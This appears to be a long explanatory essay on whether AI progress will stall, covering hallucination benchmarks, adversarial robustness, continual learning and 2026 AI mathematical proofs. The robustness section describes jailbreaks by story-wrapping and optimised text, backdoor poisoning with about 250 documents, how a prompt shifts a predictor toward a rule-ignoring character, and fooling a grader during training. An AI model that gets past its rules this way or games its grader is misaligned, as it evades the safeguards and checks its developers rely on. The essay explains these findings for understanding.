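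Abstaining lowers a model's accuracy, because some guesses are right. Argon's accuracy was five points lower than Gemini 3.1 Pro's and 13 points lower than that of GPT-6 Astra, which guessed on 51 per cent of the questions it couldn't answer correctly. Artificial Analysis also calculates a net score, which subtracts a point for each wrong answer. On this score, Argon and GPT-6 Astra were almost level, at 42 and 43. With a three-point penalty, Argon would lead by roughly 28 to 6. A developer whose customers want bold suggestions could reasonably prefer the model that guesses more often.

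Benchmarks have begun to reward models for avoiding wrong guesses. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy on this test 10 per cent of the weight in the firm's main index and avoiding wrong guesses another 5 per cent. If developers train for the index, the rate of wrong guesses may fall elsewhere too.

The habit of guessing is a poor example of a lasting obstacle to superintelligence, since developers can apparently reduce it a great deal in the models they already have. Lack of knowledge is a separate problem. Argon fails to give a full answer to half the questions, and a search engine can fill only some of the gaps. Artificial Analysis points out that a model needs enough knowledge to search for the right thing. For example, a model asked about MCP should look up "Model Context Protocol", a standard for connecting models to tools, rather than another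 phrase with the same initials.

Short factual questions are also easier to train on, because each has a known answer. A model writing a long research report may make a hundred small assumptions, and there is no answer key for which ones it should have flagged as uncertain. Progress on AA-Omniscience is therefore weaker evidence about whether models are getting better at flagging such assumptions.

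### Opponents who search for a weakness

Tests with fixed questions don't show how a model copes with someone trying to make it fail. The clearest example comes from Go, where computers have been far better than people for years. In 2023 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues reported that they had trained a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. Their program won over 97 per cent of its games against KataGo, although human amateurs can beat it.

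The attacking program let KataGo build a large ring of stones and then slowly surrounded it, and KataGo did not respond until it was too late to save the stones. The attacker still won most games when KataGo searched millions of positions before each move. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of Wang's co-authors, learned the trick and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help.

KataGo's developers then trained it on positions of this type. In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues tested that version and two other defences, and newly trained attackers beat all three most of the time. One of the defences replaced KataGo's usual network with a transformer, so changing the architecture does not necessarily remove the weakness.

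Similarly, a user can sometimes get a language model to break its rules by wrapping a forbidden request in a story or by adding text that an algorithm has optimised for the purpose. In 2024 Nikolaus Howe and colleagues measured whether size protects against such attacks, using models of up to about 12 billion parameters. Size alone gave little and inconsistent protection. Larger models learned more from adversarial training, in which developers train a model on examples of attacks. But attackers also succeeded more often when they used more computing power, and at the sizes tested they gained more from added computing power than defenders did. The trends suggested that defenders might gain the advantage with much larger models.

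Attackers can also tamper with the training text. Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute showed in 2025 that about 250 planted documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a certain phrase. The number was about the same for models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters, even though the larger model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text.

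Genewein and colleagues suggest that some vulnerability may be inherent in optimal predictors. For example, suppose a predictor starts with odds of 10,000 to 1 that a text comes from a careful assistant and not from a character who ignores all rules. An attacker then adds lines that the character is twice as likely to write as the assistant. After 14 lines, the odds have shifted by a factor of 2^14, or 16,384, and now favour the character. This is the correct way to update on the text, so making the predictor more accurate would not help.

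However, a deployed assistant is no longer a pure predictor, because developers train it to treat some instructions as binding whatever else the text contains. They can also add separate models that screen inputs and outputs. Anthropic reported in early 2025 that such screening cut the success rate of a large set of attacks on one of its models from 86 to 4.4 per cent. Some people still got past it in a public contest soon afterwards. As with guessing, training and the harness have reduced the fault more than size has, but here nobody has come close to removing it.

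Superintelligence may arrive even if AI systems remain easy to trick. The Go program KataGo kept its blind spot and still beat every human who didn't know about it, and an AI scientist could make discoveries despite a similar weakness. The fault matters more in work that involves an opponent, such as computer security or negotiation. It could also slow AI research. When developers use one model to grade another's work, training has the same effect as an opponent, because it rewards an answer that fools the grader as much as a good one.

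## Can a model keep learning after its training ends?

People usually learn to stop repeating a mistake at work. A released language model can't do this by itself, because its weights stay the same however much people use it. Critics therefore often name continual learning as the missing ability. The LessWrong post *Are we in a continual learning overhang?* notes that its absence is the first reason the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gave for expecting AGI later than many people at the leading labs do.

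The post describes the weights and the context window as two memories with no path between them. If a model discovers that a company's database stores some prices in cents and others in dollars, it can save a note and read it next month. Skills are harder to write down. An employee who has handled a few hundred customer complaints may be able to tell which ones are serious but be unable to explain how.

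### Why new training can damage old skills

The obvious remedy is to keep training the model on what happens at work, but training a network on new material damages abilities it already had. This problem is called catastrophic forgetting, and *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark paper, traces its discovery to 1989.

Even a network with two weights can get worse at an old task when it learns a new one. Suppose it predicts the price of a drink by adding one weight for coffee and one for milk. Both weights are 2, so it correctly predicts that coffee with milk costs 4. A developer then trains it only on black coffee, which costs 3. Training raises the coffee weight to 3 but doesn't change the milk weight, since none of the new examples contain milk. The network now gets black coffee right but predicts 5 for coffee with milk instead of 4.

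Weights of 3 for coffee and 1 for milk would get both prices right, and training on a mix of examples of both drinks would find them. Developers can therefore reduce forgetting by mixing old examples with new ones, though this takes more computation as the old material accumulates. Forgetting also depends on how much the old and new examples rely on the same weights. If the new drink had been tea, with its own weight, learning its price would not have changed the model's price for coffee with milk.

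The essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues that scale has made forgetting much less serious. In wider networks, the changes needed for different tasks overlap less. Pretrained models also forget less than models trained from scratch, and this advantage grows with size. It also points out that developers already train language models in several very different stages, which would not work if each stage erased what the model learned in the one before. This is evidence against the second premise of the stall argument, at least for forgetting.

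A model can still forget much of what it knew when developers train it carelessly on a narrow set of facts. In 2025 Jessy Lin and colleagues at Meta taught a model new facts and retested it on general-knowledge questions. After ordinary training, its score fell by 89 per cent. When they instead used a network with a large bank of memory slots and changed only the slots most specific to the new facts, the score fell by 11 per cent and the model learned the new facts just as well.

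According to the essay, cumulative learning is the harder problem. A mathematician who knows hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster, and may then understand the earlier ones better. Language models have trained on a huge number of tasks, but they don't reliably learn a new field as quickly as that experience would suggest.

### Byrnes's argument about imitation

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* that training a model to imitate learners doesn't give it their ability to learn. He imagines a transformer trained to predict the moves of another network as that network learns the video game Breakout by trial and error, changing its weights over a million rounds of practice. Developers then freeze the transformer's weights. To continue the imitation, the transformer would have to compute how millions of further weight changes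 would affect the other network, using only the temporary values in its own layers. Byrnes thinks this is hopeless in practice. On this view, a model trained to imitate human writing can acquire the writers' knowledge but not their ability to keep learning.

In the discussion below the post, Byrnes gives another example. Suppose a developer removes all linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices, from a model's training text, then puts several linear algebra textbooks in its context window. Byrnes predicts that the model could not answer hard questions that go beyond the books. A reader has to understand matrices before matrix multiplication, and matrix multiplication before eigenvectors. A student's brain changes as she works through the books over several weeks, so a sentence that made no sense in the first week is clear by the fourth. The model has to work everything out afresh in each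 pass through its limited number of layers.

One commenter replied that the model could write its own explanations as it went along. Once it had written a good explanation of what a matrix is, its early layers could process that explanation quickly, leaving the later layers free for the next idea. Byrnes answered that the textbooks already contain good explanations, so the model's notes would just be more textbook material. The commenter thought that reinforcement learning might teach a model to write explanations suited to its own layers, but agreed that current models are bad at this.

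The theorems about chain of thought support the commenter's view of what is possible in principle, since a transformer that writes enough steps can carry out any practical algorithm, including a learning algorithm. Byrnes accepts this but thinks it is irrelevant to what real models will do. The dispute is therefore about efficiency. Only experiments can settle it, and nobody has tried the one with linear algebra.

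Byrnes suggests an easier test. Researchers would train a transformer on the early part of another program's learning history, stop before that program reaches its best play, and see whether the frozen transformer keeps improving beyond anything it has seen. Another commenter cited a paper that seemed to show this, but later conceded that they had misread its graph. The transformer had probably seen the other program play well and copied its strategy.

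Even if Byrnes is right, his argument applies only to models with frozen weights, which is narrower than his post's title suggests. If a developer's software collected new experience and regularly trained the model on it, the software would be doing the learning. Byrnes says that whether such a system could work is outside the scope of his post, but he also doubts that language models could invent useful concepts and train themselves on them without outside help.

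### The "frozen skills" objection

*AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, a late 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum originally titled "Frozen skills aren't general intelligence", argues that having a skill includes being able to adapt when circumstances change. It puts the chance of AGI before the end of 2032 at well below one in 1,000.

The post's main example is AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019. After studying human games, AlphaStar played the equivalent of 60,000 years against itself. A professional who played 16 hours a day from birth to age 35 would have practiced for about 23 years, roughly 1/2,600 as much as AlphaStar. Some leading players suspect that AlphaStar stopped rising in the rankings because opponents who met it repeatedly learned how to beat it, while it could not learn from them.

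This objection combines two faults that could occur separately. AlphaStar learned slowly, and it stopped learning when its training ended. An assistant that updated its weights every night but needed 500 demonstrations of each task would keep learning, but so slowly that few managers would have the patience to teach it. The post also included the question of why no language model had ever had a correct and novel idea in any academic field, which the mathematical proofs of 2026 have answered.

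### How many examples people and models need

Sample efficiency describes how few examples or attempts a learner needs to acquire a skill. Driving is a popular example. Transformer's writer needed 50 supervised hours to qualify for a licence in Florida, while Waymo's driverless cars have covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation. At 30 miles an hour, 50 hours is 1,500 miles, so Waymo's road mileage alone is over 130,000 times greater.

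The comparison leaves out most of what the learner driver already knows. By 16, a person has spent years watching objects move, judging distances and sitting in cars. Evolution also gave them a brain suited to the job. Transformer mentions that babies only minutes old prefer to look at shapes arranged like a face.

Waymo's total also overstates how far its cars had to drive to learn, because much of it came from carrying passengers after the cars could already drive well. The comparison uses two very different standards. A driving test checks basic competence, and new drivers crash far more often than experienced ones. The United States has a little over one road death per 100 million miles, so a fleet would need to drive roughly 250 million miles without a death just to show with 95 per cent confidence that it beats that rate. The gap in sample efficiency is real, but these figures don't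 measure its size.

A better test is to have people and models learn the same unfamiliar task. *Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared 32 adults with eight openly available reasoning models on simple video games. The players had to discover the rules themselves, and objects were identified only by colour. Networks that learned each game from scratch, as AlphaStar largely did, needed orders of magnitude more moves than people to win a level for the first time. The reasoning models needed about as many moves as people, although their weights were frozen and they had not been trained on the games. Their instructions did include general hints about games of this kind.

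According to the paper's main text, people solved 75 per cent of levels and the models solved between 11 and 65 per cent, under somewhat different time limits. After winning a level once, people typically needed 32 moves to win it again, while the models needed 45 to 88, often because they repeated their first route, including its detours. The larger Qwen models did this less, and the DeepSeek models almost never did.

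Newer models do better. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Learn2Play Bench*, wrote 20 text games with rules that nobody would guess. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work doesn't. Each player had five or ten rounds at a game, and the last column shows how much the score improved between the first few rounds and the last few:

| Player | Best round | Average round | Improvement |
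|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 61.0 | 23.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.2 | 56.1 | 23.8 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 72.5 | 51.1 | 25.2 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 34.0 | 22.3 | 9.2 |
| Top human player | 84.3 | 53.5 | 21.6 |
| Top five human players | 75.1 | 47.1 | 17.1 |

The top human player had the highest peak score, which Li and colleagues emphasise, but Opus 5.5 had the better average. The top players were also chosen by their peak scores, which favours the humans on that measure. Opus 5.5 beat the top five people on all three measures. The people explored a wider variety of strategies, while models sometimes settled for one that partly worked.

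Other comparisons of models with people gave mixed results. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026), models that reasoned at length matched or beat 50 people at drawing conclusions from evidence, but not at choosing which evidence to collect. *How Far Can LLMs Improve from Experience?* (2025) found that people improved faster and more steadily than models at games such as Twenty Questions, though the study tested only eight people. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) reports that a GPT model clearly outperformed people on the Iowa Gambling Task, in which players learn by experience which decks of cards pay best. The task is famous in psychology, so the model may have recognised it.

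People also vary a great deal. In *Language and Experience* (2025), the typical participant solved nine of ten new games within ten lives, but in one game 40 per cent of people finished fewer than two of the four levels.

The best models therefore seem to learn short text games about as efficiently as people do, provided everything they learn fits in the context window. Training a network's weights from scratch takes far more experience. The driving and StarCraft figures mostly describe this kind of training, but critics often cite them as if they applied to both kinds of learning.

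### Long inputs, notes and retrieval

If models learn well from text in front of them, a harness could keep supplying the right text. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests several ways to do this. Its six tasks include forecasting sales, playing poker and answering 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with confusing labels. Halfway through the database task, the names and formats of some tables change, so part of what the model has learned becomes wrong.

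They ran each system twice, once with its memory and once starting afresh on every problem. The gain is the improvement from memory as a share of the greatest improvement possible:

gain = (score with memory − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

A system that scores 40 out of 100 without memory and 55 with it has a gain of 15/60, or 25 per cent. This separates learning from being good at the task to begin with. The average gains were:

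| Type of memory | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in the context window | 25.4% | 20.1% | 6.2% |
| Notes the model writes for itself | 18.2% | 7.8% | 9.4% |
| Coding harness that summarises long histories | 23.9% | 14.6% | – |
| Retrieval of relevant memories (Mem0) | – | 20.2% | – |
| Playbook updated after each problem (ACE) | – | 8.6% | – |

Asawa and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that simply keeping the full history beats dedicated memory systems. With GPT-5.4, retrieval did as well as the full history at about the same cost, and Gemini did slightly better with notes. Most of these figures also have margins of error of three to nine points. But the elaborate playbook was clearly poor value, at $63 a run compared with $18 for GPT-5.4's full history.

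Given its full history, Sonnet learned a lot about sales and radio signals but almost nothing from a series of epidemiological studies, where spurious correlations seemed to mislead it. Models also persisted in early mistakes after feedback had exposed them. The 25 per cent gain sounds low but is hard to judge, because nobody measured how much a human expert would gain and the maximum may be unattainable.

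Summaries can turn a mistake into a rule. In one of Li and colleagues' games, players combine ingredients to make gems. After one combination failed, a system that rewrites its own instructions wrote an instruction to avoid many others, including one that would have worked. A model with the complete record can go back and reconsider. But Claude Opus 5 improved most with a harness that let it decide when to look up earlier results, run calculations and check a plan. Its score rose by 21.3 points over the rounds with this harness and by 11.4 when it simply received the full history, and it fell by 5.1 when the model had no memory between rounds.

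A full history eventually outgrows the context window, and the harness then has to summarise it or select from it. Asawa and colleagues' tasks had only tens of problems each, while an employee may deal with thousands in a year. *Learning on the Job* (2026) cites a study by Zahn and Chana in which summarising lost 60 per cent of the facts and silently dropped some instructions about how to behave. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) lists four points at which a memory can fail: the system may not keep it, may not find it again, may not use it, or may use it without doing any better. The paper concludes that current agents can't reliably improve over long deployments.

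*Continual Learning Exam* is weaker evidence for this than it seems, although it tests realistic work. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 tasks for it, each with five linked assignments that an agent has to pass in order. In one task, the agent maintains the design of a computer chip, first listing the available fixes and later applying them and writing to customers about the bugs. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7 per cent of the assignments and finished 23.3 per cent of the tasks, even with feedback and a second attempt.

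Failing an assignment ends the task, and the remaining assignments count as failed. An agent that passed 76 per cent of the assignments it reached would therefore pass 47 per cent overall and finish 25 per cent of tasks, whether or not it learned anything on the way. To pass an assignment, the agent has to meet all of its criteria, which number about 27 on average. The exam shows that long professional projects are still difficult for agents, but without a comparison run in which the agent has no memory, it can't show how much of the difficulty comes from poor learning.

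### Updating the weights during use

Several newer methods store in a model's weights what it has learned from its context window. One method shows a worked example to a copy of the model and trains the original to give similar answers without it. In early 2026, Idan Shenfeld and colleagues reported that this taught a model several skills one after another with much less forgetting than ordinary training on examples.

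Sakana AI, a Japanese company, published a faster method called Doc-to-LoRA in February 2026. A second network reads a document and immediately produces a small set of extra weights for the language model, which can then answer questions about the document without having it in its context window. In one test, the method could find a single fact planted in documents more than four times as long as that window. Finding one fact is much easier than learning a trade, and Byrnes doesn't count such methods as real continual learning. Asawa and colleagues did not test any method that changes weights, so it is unclear how such methods compare with a long history or good notes.

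Some companies already retrain a model on its users' work. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has updated its Composer model as often as every five hours using feedback from real sessions. Every user gets the same new version, so the updates improve the product but don't teach the model about any one customer's business. As of December 2026, no leading laboratory appears to have released a general model whose weights keep changing as each customer uses it. Agents such as Claude Code and Codex save notes and reusable instructions instead.

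Cost is one obstacle to training a model on its users' conversations after release. A laboratory with millions of customers would have to train and store separate weights for each of them, or train shared weights on everyone's conversations and risk revealing one customer's secrets to another. It would also have to decide which conversations to learn from, since users are often wrong and some would try to corrupt the model. Safety tests run in March would be a less reliable guide to the model's behavior in June, because its weights would have changed.

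### New releases and knowledge that stays at work

Frequent new releases may make it less necessary for each model to keep learning after training. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra within about five months, and each could learn from more recent text and from its predecessor's failures. A commenter on Byrnes's post suggests treating the whole series as the learner. Someone who watched ChatGPT for several years without knowing how it worked would conclude that it had learned from its mistakes. An employee who improved that much every few months would be remarkable, even if all the learning happened overnight.

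But a new release can learn only from data that reaches its developer. It will contain more knowledge of chemistry than the last one, but not of why a particular factory stopped using a certain supplier or which forms a hospital's staff don't read. Much of this knowledge is confidential or unwritten. Notes and retrieval can supply the written part, but the 2026 experiments suggest they do so imperfectly. This is a good reason to expect AI to take over many ordinary jobs more slowly than its test scores suggest.

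A model's inability to keep learning after training is a weaker reason to expect a delay in superintelligence, because the workplace that matters most for building better AI is the AI laboratory, which can train its next model on its own code, experiment logs and internal discussions. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* makes the related point that a language model may learn a new area of mathematics less efficiently than a mathematician and still make discoveries in it.

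## Can current models form new concepts and choose good research problems?

Original research takes at least three abilities: solving problems that someone has already posed, such as proving a known conjecture; inventing new concepts when existing ones can't express the answer; and deciding which problems are worth years of work. In early 2025 critics doubted that language models had any of these abilities. AI has since proved famous conjectures, so the doubts now centre on inventing concepts and choosing problems.

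An example from physics shows what inventing a concept involves. Physicists once thought that light travelled through an invisible medium called the ether. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley split a beam of light along two perpendicular paths to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, and found no sign of it. Hendrik Lorentz kept the ether and proposed that objects moving through it shrink just enough to hide the effect, as Asimov Press recounts in *Designing AI for Disruptive Science*. Einstein dropped the ether and changed what physicists mean by length and time. Lorentz's finished theory predicted the same measurements as Einstein's, so the data alone could not decide between them.

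### The abstraction barrier

Alexander Lerchner of Google DeepMind argues that a program can't find new basic concepts by computation alone. A computer manipulates symbols, and he thinks only a being that experiences the world can connect new symbols to it. Genewein and colleagues, including Lerchner, call this limit the abstraction barrier. If this barrier exists, today's models get concepts such as force and causality from human writing and can recombine them, but could not have found them in raw data.

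Genewein and colleagues describe a thought experiment in which developers train a modern model on the usual amount of text, but restrict it to what people knew about science before Newton. They think it highly improbable that the model would reason its way to general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, without calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism to start from.

That is surely right, but people would fail this test too. Physicists took more than two centuries to get from Newton's theory of gravity to Einstein's, with the help of many new measurements. Demis Hassabis has suggested a fairer version, asking whether a model whose knowledge stopped in 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

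Genewein and colleagues think millions of AI systems might be superintelligent together despite the barrier. This is doubtful if the systems are copies of one another. A million physicists who all believed in the ether might only have produced a more elaborate version of Lorentz's theory.

There is some evidence that computation can produce new concepts. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing only against itself. Lisa Schut and colleagues later extracted patterns from its network that seemed absent from human play, and taught them to four grandmasters using example positions. The grandmasters then did better on similar positions. Lerchner could answer that people had already turned chess into symbols by writing down its rules, which nobody has done for cell biology.

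Zahavy (2026) argues in *LLMs can't jump* that AI has mastered finding patterns in data and is quickly mastering formal proof, but has no mechanism for abduction, which means inventing a hypothesis to explain something puzzling. Zahavy's main example is general relativity, because Einstein had so little data in which to find a pattern.

*LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) argues that leaps like Einstein's don't require a body, even though he started from a thought experiment about a person in a falling lift. Its counterexample is Max Planck's hypothesis that energy comes in discrete amounts, which arose from a contradiction within mathematical theory. Planck was also trying to fit new measurements of heat radiation, but he received them as numbers, and a model could do the same. The paper adds that Richard Feynman later reached Einstein's equations largely by deduction from special relativity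 and quantum theory, though this is weaker evidence because Feynman already knew the result.

Yuan Cao, who blames fixed weights for models' lack of new ideas, told Transformer that a language model is like a very dense net. He said more data and parameters make the mesh finer but always leave some holes. This claim is hard to test unless someone says in advance where a hole is. Cao's startup has a system that combines a language model with symbolic reasoning. In the startup's example, an engineer asked for a 3D-printed sheet that was strong, flexible and light, and the system proposed a layered lattice like a butterfly's wing. But scientists have published papers on such lattices for decades, and Claude Opus 4.8 designed something similar when Transformer's writer and editor gave it the same problem.

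### Models trained only on old books

Researchers can test the abstraction barrier by training models on historical text. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. They want to see whether such models can arrive at later inventions, such as Igor Sikorsky's helicopter of 1935 or the machines in Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computation. Their April 2026 announcement doesn't report any such discovery.

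Levine and colleagues tested whether models trained on the old text could program in Python, a language from 1991. They showed the models some example programs and gave them 100 chances to solve each new problem. The models solved a few. Every correct program was either a simple one-liner or a small change to one of the examples. In one case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. This is a modest success, but the models had supposedly read nothing about digital computers, and larger ones did slowly but steadily better.

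Modern text leaks into the training data through wrong dates and through introductions and footnotes added later. The 13-billion-parameter model can give some details of the Second World War and the founding of the United Nations. If a model like this produced general relativity, researchers would have to rule out leaked text as the source.

*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) reports training a 7-billion-parameter model with a cut-off close to the one Hassabis suggested. Only 54 billion tokens of text were available to train it.

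Both models are too weak for a failure to mean much. By the rule C = 6ND, training the larger one took about a thirtieth of the computing power that DeepMind used for Chinchilla in 2022, and nobody expected Chinchilla to make major discoveries in physics. The supply of old text also limits how capable a larger model could be. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. If such a model failed to discover general relativity, the most likely reason would be that it was bad at physics generally, so only a success would be informative.

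An experiment on the number zero has the same weakness. In *Mathematics for and by human cognition* (2026), Zeng and colleagues found that a GPT-2 model trained on ordinary language did not come up with zero by itself, but learned it quickly from a few examples. The paper suggests that inventing abstractions may take a new architecture and not just scale. But GPT-2 is a tiny model from 2019, and most people also learned about zero from somebody else. Even the Romans had no numeral for it.

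### What critics said in early 2025

In *My model of what is going on with LLMs* (2025), Cole Wyeth wrote that language models had made "precisely zero novel connections or insights in any area of science". Because these models know far more than any person, Wyeth inferred from this failure that they lacked some kind of thinking altogether.

Commenters objected, and Abram Demski passed on a story about a chemist who asked a model for help when stuck on one step of a synthesis. The model suggested a change that worked, and the chemist could not find the idea anywhere online. Another commenter noted that almost no humans have done anything important in science either, and asked what Wyeth would think if an AI became the main contributor to a paper in pure mathematics or theoretical physics. Wyeth answered that a correct and reasonably novel paper of this kind would "completely change my mind".

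In March 2025 Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI safety, published a broader forecast called *A Bear Case*. Ruthenis's main complaint was that models don't recognise good ideas. When people brainstorm with a model, they pick out the promising suggestions and then give the model credit for them. Ruthenis wrote that the model on its own would choose the right ones no more often than chance.

Ruthenis dismissed some reports of AI discoveries for a similar reason. In one case, scientists had given a model a problem because they already knew it could be solved, which Ruthenis called "like 90% of the work". Ruthenis predicted that training on tasks that are easy to check would not carry over to other work, and that language models would remain tools. Ruthenis did not expect AI to solve mathematics, but allowed that the other predictions might no longer hold if it did.

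### Who did what in three results of 2026

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, tightly limits how far the number of primes below any given size can stray from a simple formula. On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, writes that this is probably more Lean code than people had ever written. Rubinstein, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that four separate computer checks found no errors.

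Alpöge chose the problem, which he had hoped to attack since he was a student. He wanted to combine two ideas that had worked in a much simpler setting, and he guided Claude to the part of the full problem that most resembled that setting. After that, by his account, Claude did more and more of the work and was far ahead of him by the end.

Alpöge's favourite example involves Sergei Stepanov's older proof of a similar result about curves. Stepanov's method depends on functions whose zeros are repeated many times, and whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a repeated zero. The substitute was a chain of theta lifts, a known operation that turns one highly symmetric function into another. Claude proposed using √X lifts when the argument deals with numbers up to X. For numbers up to a million, that means a thousand lifts in a row, which Alpöge expects to astonish other mathematicians.

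Subhash Khot proposed the Unique Games Conjecture in 2002. It is about colouring the points of a network in which every link has a rule that pairs each colour at one end with exactly one colour at the other. Some networks have a colouring that obeys nearly all the rules, while in others every colouring breaks nearly all of them. The conjecture is that telling these two kinds of network apart is NP-hard, which means at least as hard as thousands of problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently.

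OpenAI released an AI proof of the conjecture on 6 October. Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction. On the same day, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematical problems. According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the company had given its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. So people chose the problems, but they seem to have given little advice on how to solve them.

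The most recent of the three results, from 2 December, is a counterexample. When a globe turns on its axis, the points on the axis stay where they are, and the points in the plane of the equator stay in that plane. The invariant subspace problem, also decades old, concerns Hilbert spaces, the kind of infinite-dimensional space that physicists use in quantum mechanics. The question is whether every bounded linear operator, a well-behaved way of moving the points around, similarly keeps some smaller part of the space within itself. Matemáticas y sus fronteras reports in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026) that an internal Anthropic model built an operator that doesn't. The five-page paper is signed by Claude, and Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument.

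### New concepts or new combinations

These results meet the test Wyeth set, and the claim of zero insights is now clearly false. Ruthenis's exception doesn't quite apply, because AI hasn't solved all of mathematics, but it is far closer to applying than Ruthenis expected.

Models also do better than chance at picking good ideas, at least in mathematics. A proof checker can confirm that a step is valid, but most valid steps lead nowhere, so a system that finds a long proof must favour the promising ones. Zador's *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* compares Claude's approach to the brute force of the chess computer Deep Blue. But even Deep Blue needed a way to judge which positions were good, and a mathematician has far more possible moves than a chess player.

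It is harder to say whether any of the proofs contains a new concept. In March 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao said that a problem like the Riemann hypothesis would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a link between previously unconnected areas. As late as October, he thought it was beyond current AI. Zador writes that the proof needed no new kind of mathematics, as far as mathematicians can yet tell, but that it connects an unusual number of existing ones. It draws on 12 of the 35 fields in Zador's classification, and 29 per cent of the links between its steps join different fields. Both figures are the highest among the five proofs Zador compared, which included Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The figures are rough because Zador's software assigned steps to fields partly from file names.

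One way to tell a new concept from a clever combination is to see whether other people find it useful. In the 1840s Ernst Kummer developed ideal numbers and used them to prove many cases of Fermat's Last Theorem. They became a basic tool of algebra, and students now learn about them without hearing much about Fermat. The construction that Moshkovitz praised may turn out to be useful in this way, but it is only two months old.

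Nobody can yet judge the Riemann proof by this standard, because hardly anyone understands it. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that it would fill about 60,000 pages if written out as a paper. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide with the help of several AI models, but the draft still relies on thirteen statements that it doesn't prove. A much shorter Lean version of 76,000 lines appeared five days after the first, so the proof may contain a simple idea that people can extract.

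This evidence doesn't refute the strict form of the abstraction barrier. Lerchner's claim is about finding concepts in raw experience, and mathematicians had already turned these problems into symbols. The evidence doesn't refute Zahavy's argument either, because inventing a construction for a proof differs from explaining a strange measurement. But both claims now cover a much smaller part of research than Wyeth's did.

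### Choosing what to work on

Mathematicians had posed all three problems long before an AI solved them. The problems were also famous, so people already knew that the answers would matter. In most research, the choice of problem is less obvious, and researchers call the ability to choose well "taste".

In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) argues that AI is improving much faster at engineering than at forming new concepts and choosing research problems. Lambert kept hearing from leading people in the industry that AI would soon be better than them at their jobs, and thinks they are impressed by how well models now write code and run experiments. These skills will make it much easier to try out ideas, so good ideas will become more valuable compared with good execution, but Lambert doesn't expect the models themselves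 to become dramatically better researchers. This is an experienced person's judgement and isn't based on measurements. Lambert also expects AI to automate a good deal within two or three years, including research on architectures and training data for the current type of model.

Two older experiments measured taste more directly. In 2024 Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto asked experts on language models to rate research ideas without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. The experts rated the AI's ideas as more novel. The next year, 43 researchers each spent over 100 hours carrying out one of the ideas, and other experts reviewed the results. Ratings fell much further for the AI's ideas than for the human ones, and the human ideas scored higher on several measures.

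Those models are now old, and current ones would probably do better. The experiment also shows that human experts are bad at judging ideas in advance, which makes it hard to use their ratings to train a model.

### Learning without an automatic check

Mathematics is well suited to reinforcement learning because a computer can check a proof in minutes or hours. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that forecasters still expected a proof in 2035 a week before one was found. Eliezer Yudkowsky concluded that the same methods should make AI very good at anything people can test definitively.

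A developer who wants to reward a model for choosing good research questions needs to know which questions were good. Finding out can take a team several years for a single question, and a training run may need many thousands of results. Each result is also hard to interpret, because a team can fail on a good question if its equipment is bad, or succeed with a poor one if its members are brilliant. Transformer describes this as a general problem with open-ended work, where it is hard to tell which action deserved the reward.

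Even in mathematics, a proof checker doesn't solve the problem of choosing what to prove, because it checks only whether proofs are correct. A model could produce millions of provable theorems that interest no one, such as one stating the sum of the first thousand primes.

Developers could instead use past research, where the results are already known. In 2025 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues took pairs of competing ideas from published AI research and asked models which had done better on benchmarks. Standard models such as OpenAI's o3 were no better than chance. But when the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on thousands of earlier pairs and let it look up related papers, it chose correctly 77 per cent of the time. On a set of ideas about language processing, it scored 64 per cent and human experts scored 49 per cent.

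So models can learn at least some kinds of taste. But picking the better of two ideas for improving a benchmark is much easier than finding an important question. The record of past research is also biased, because nobody knows what would have come of the questions that researchers ignored.

### Experiments that take time

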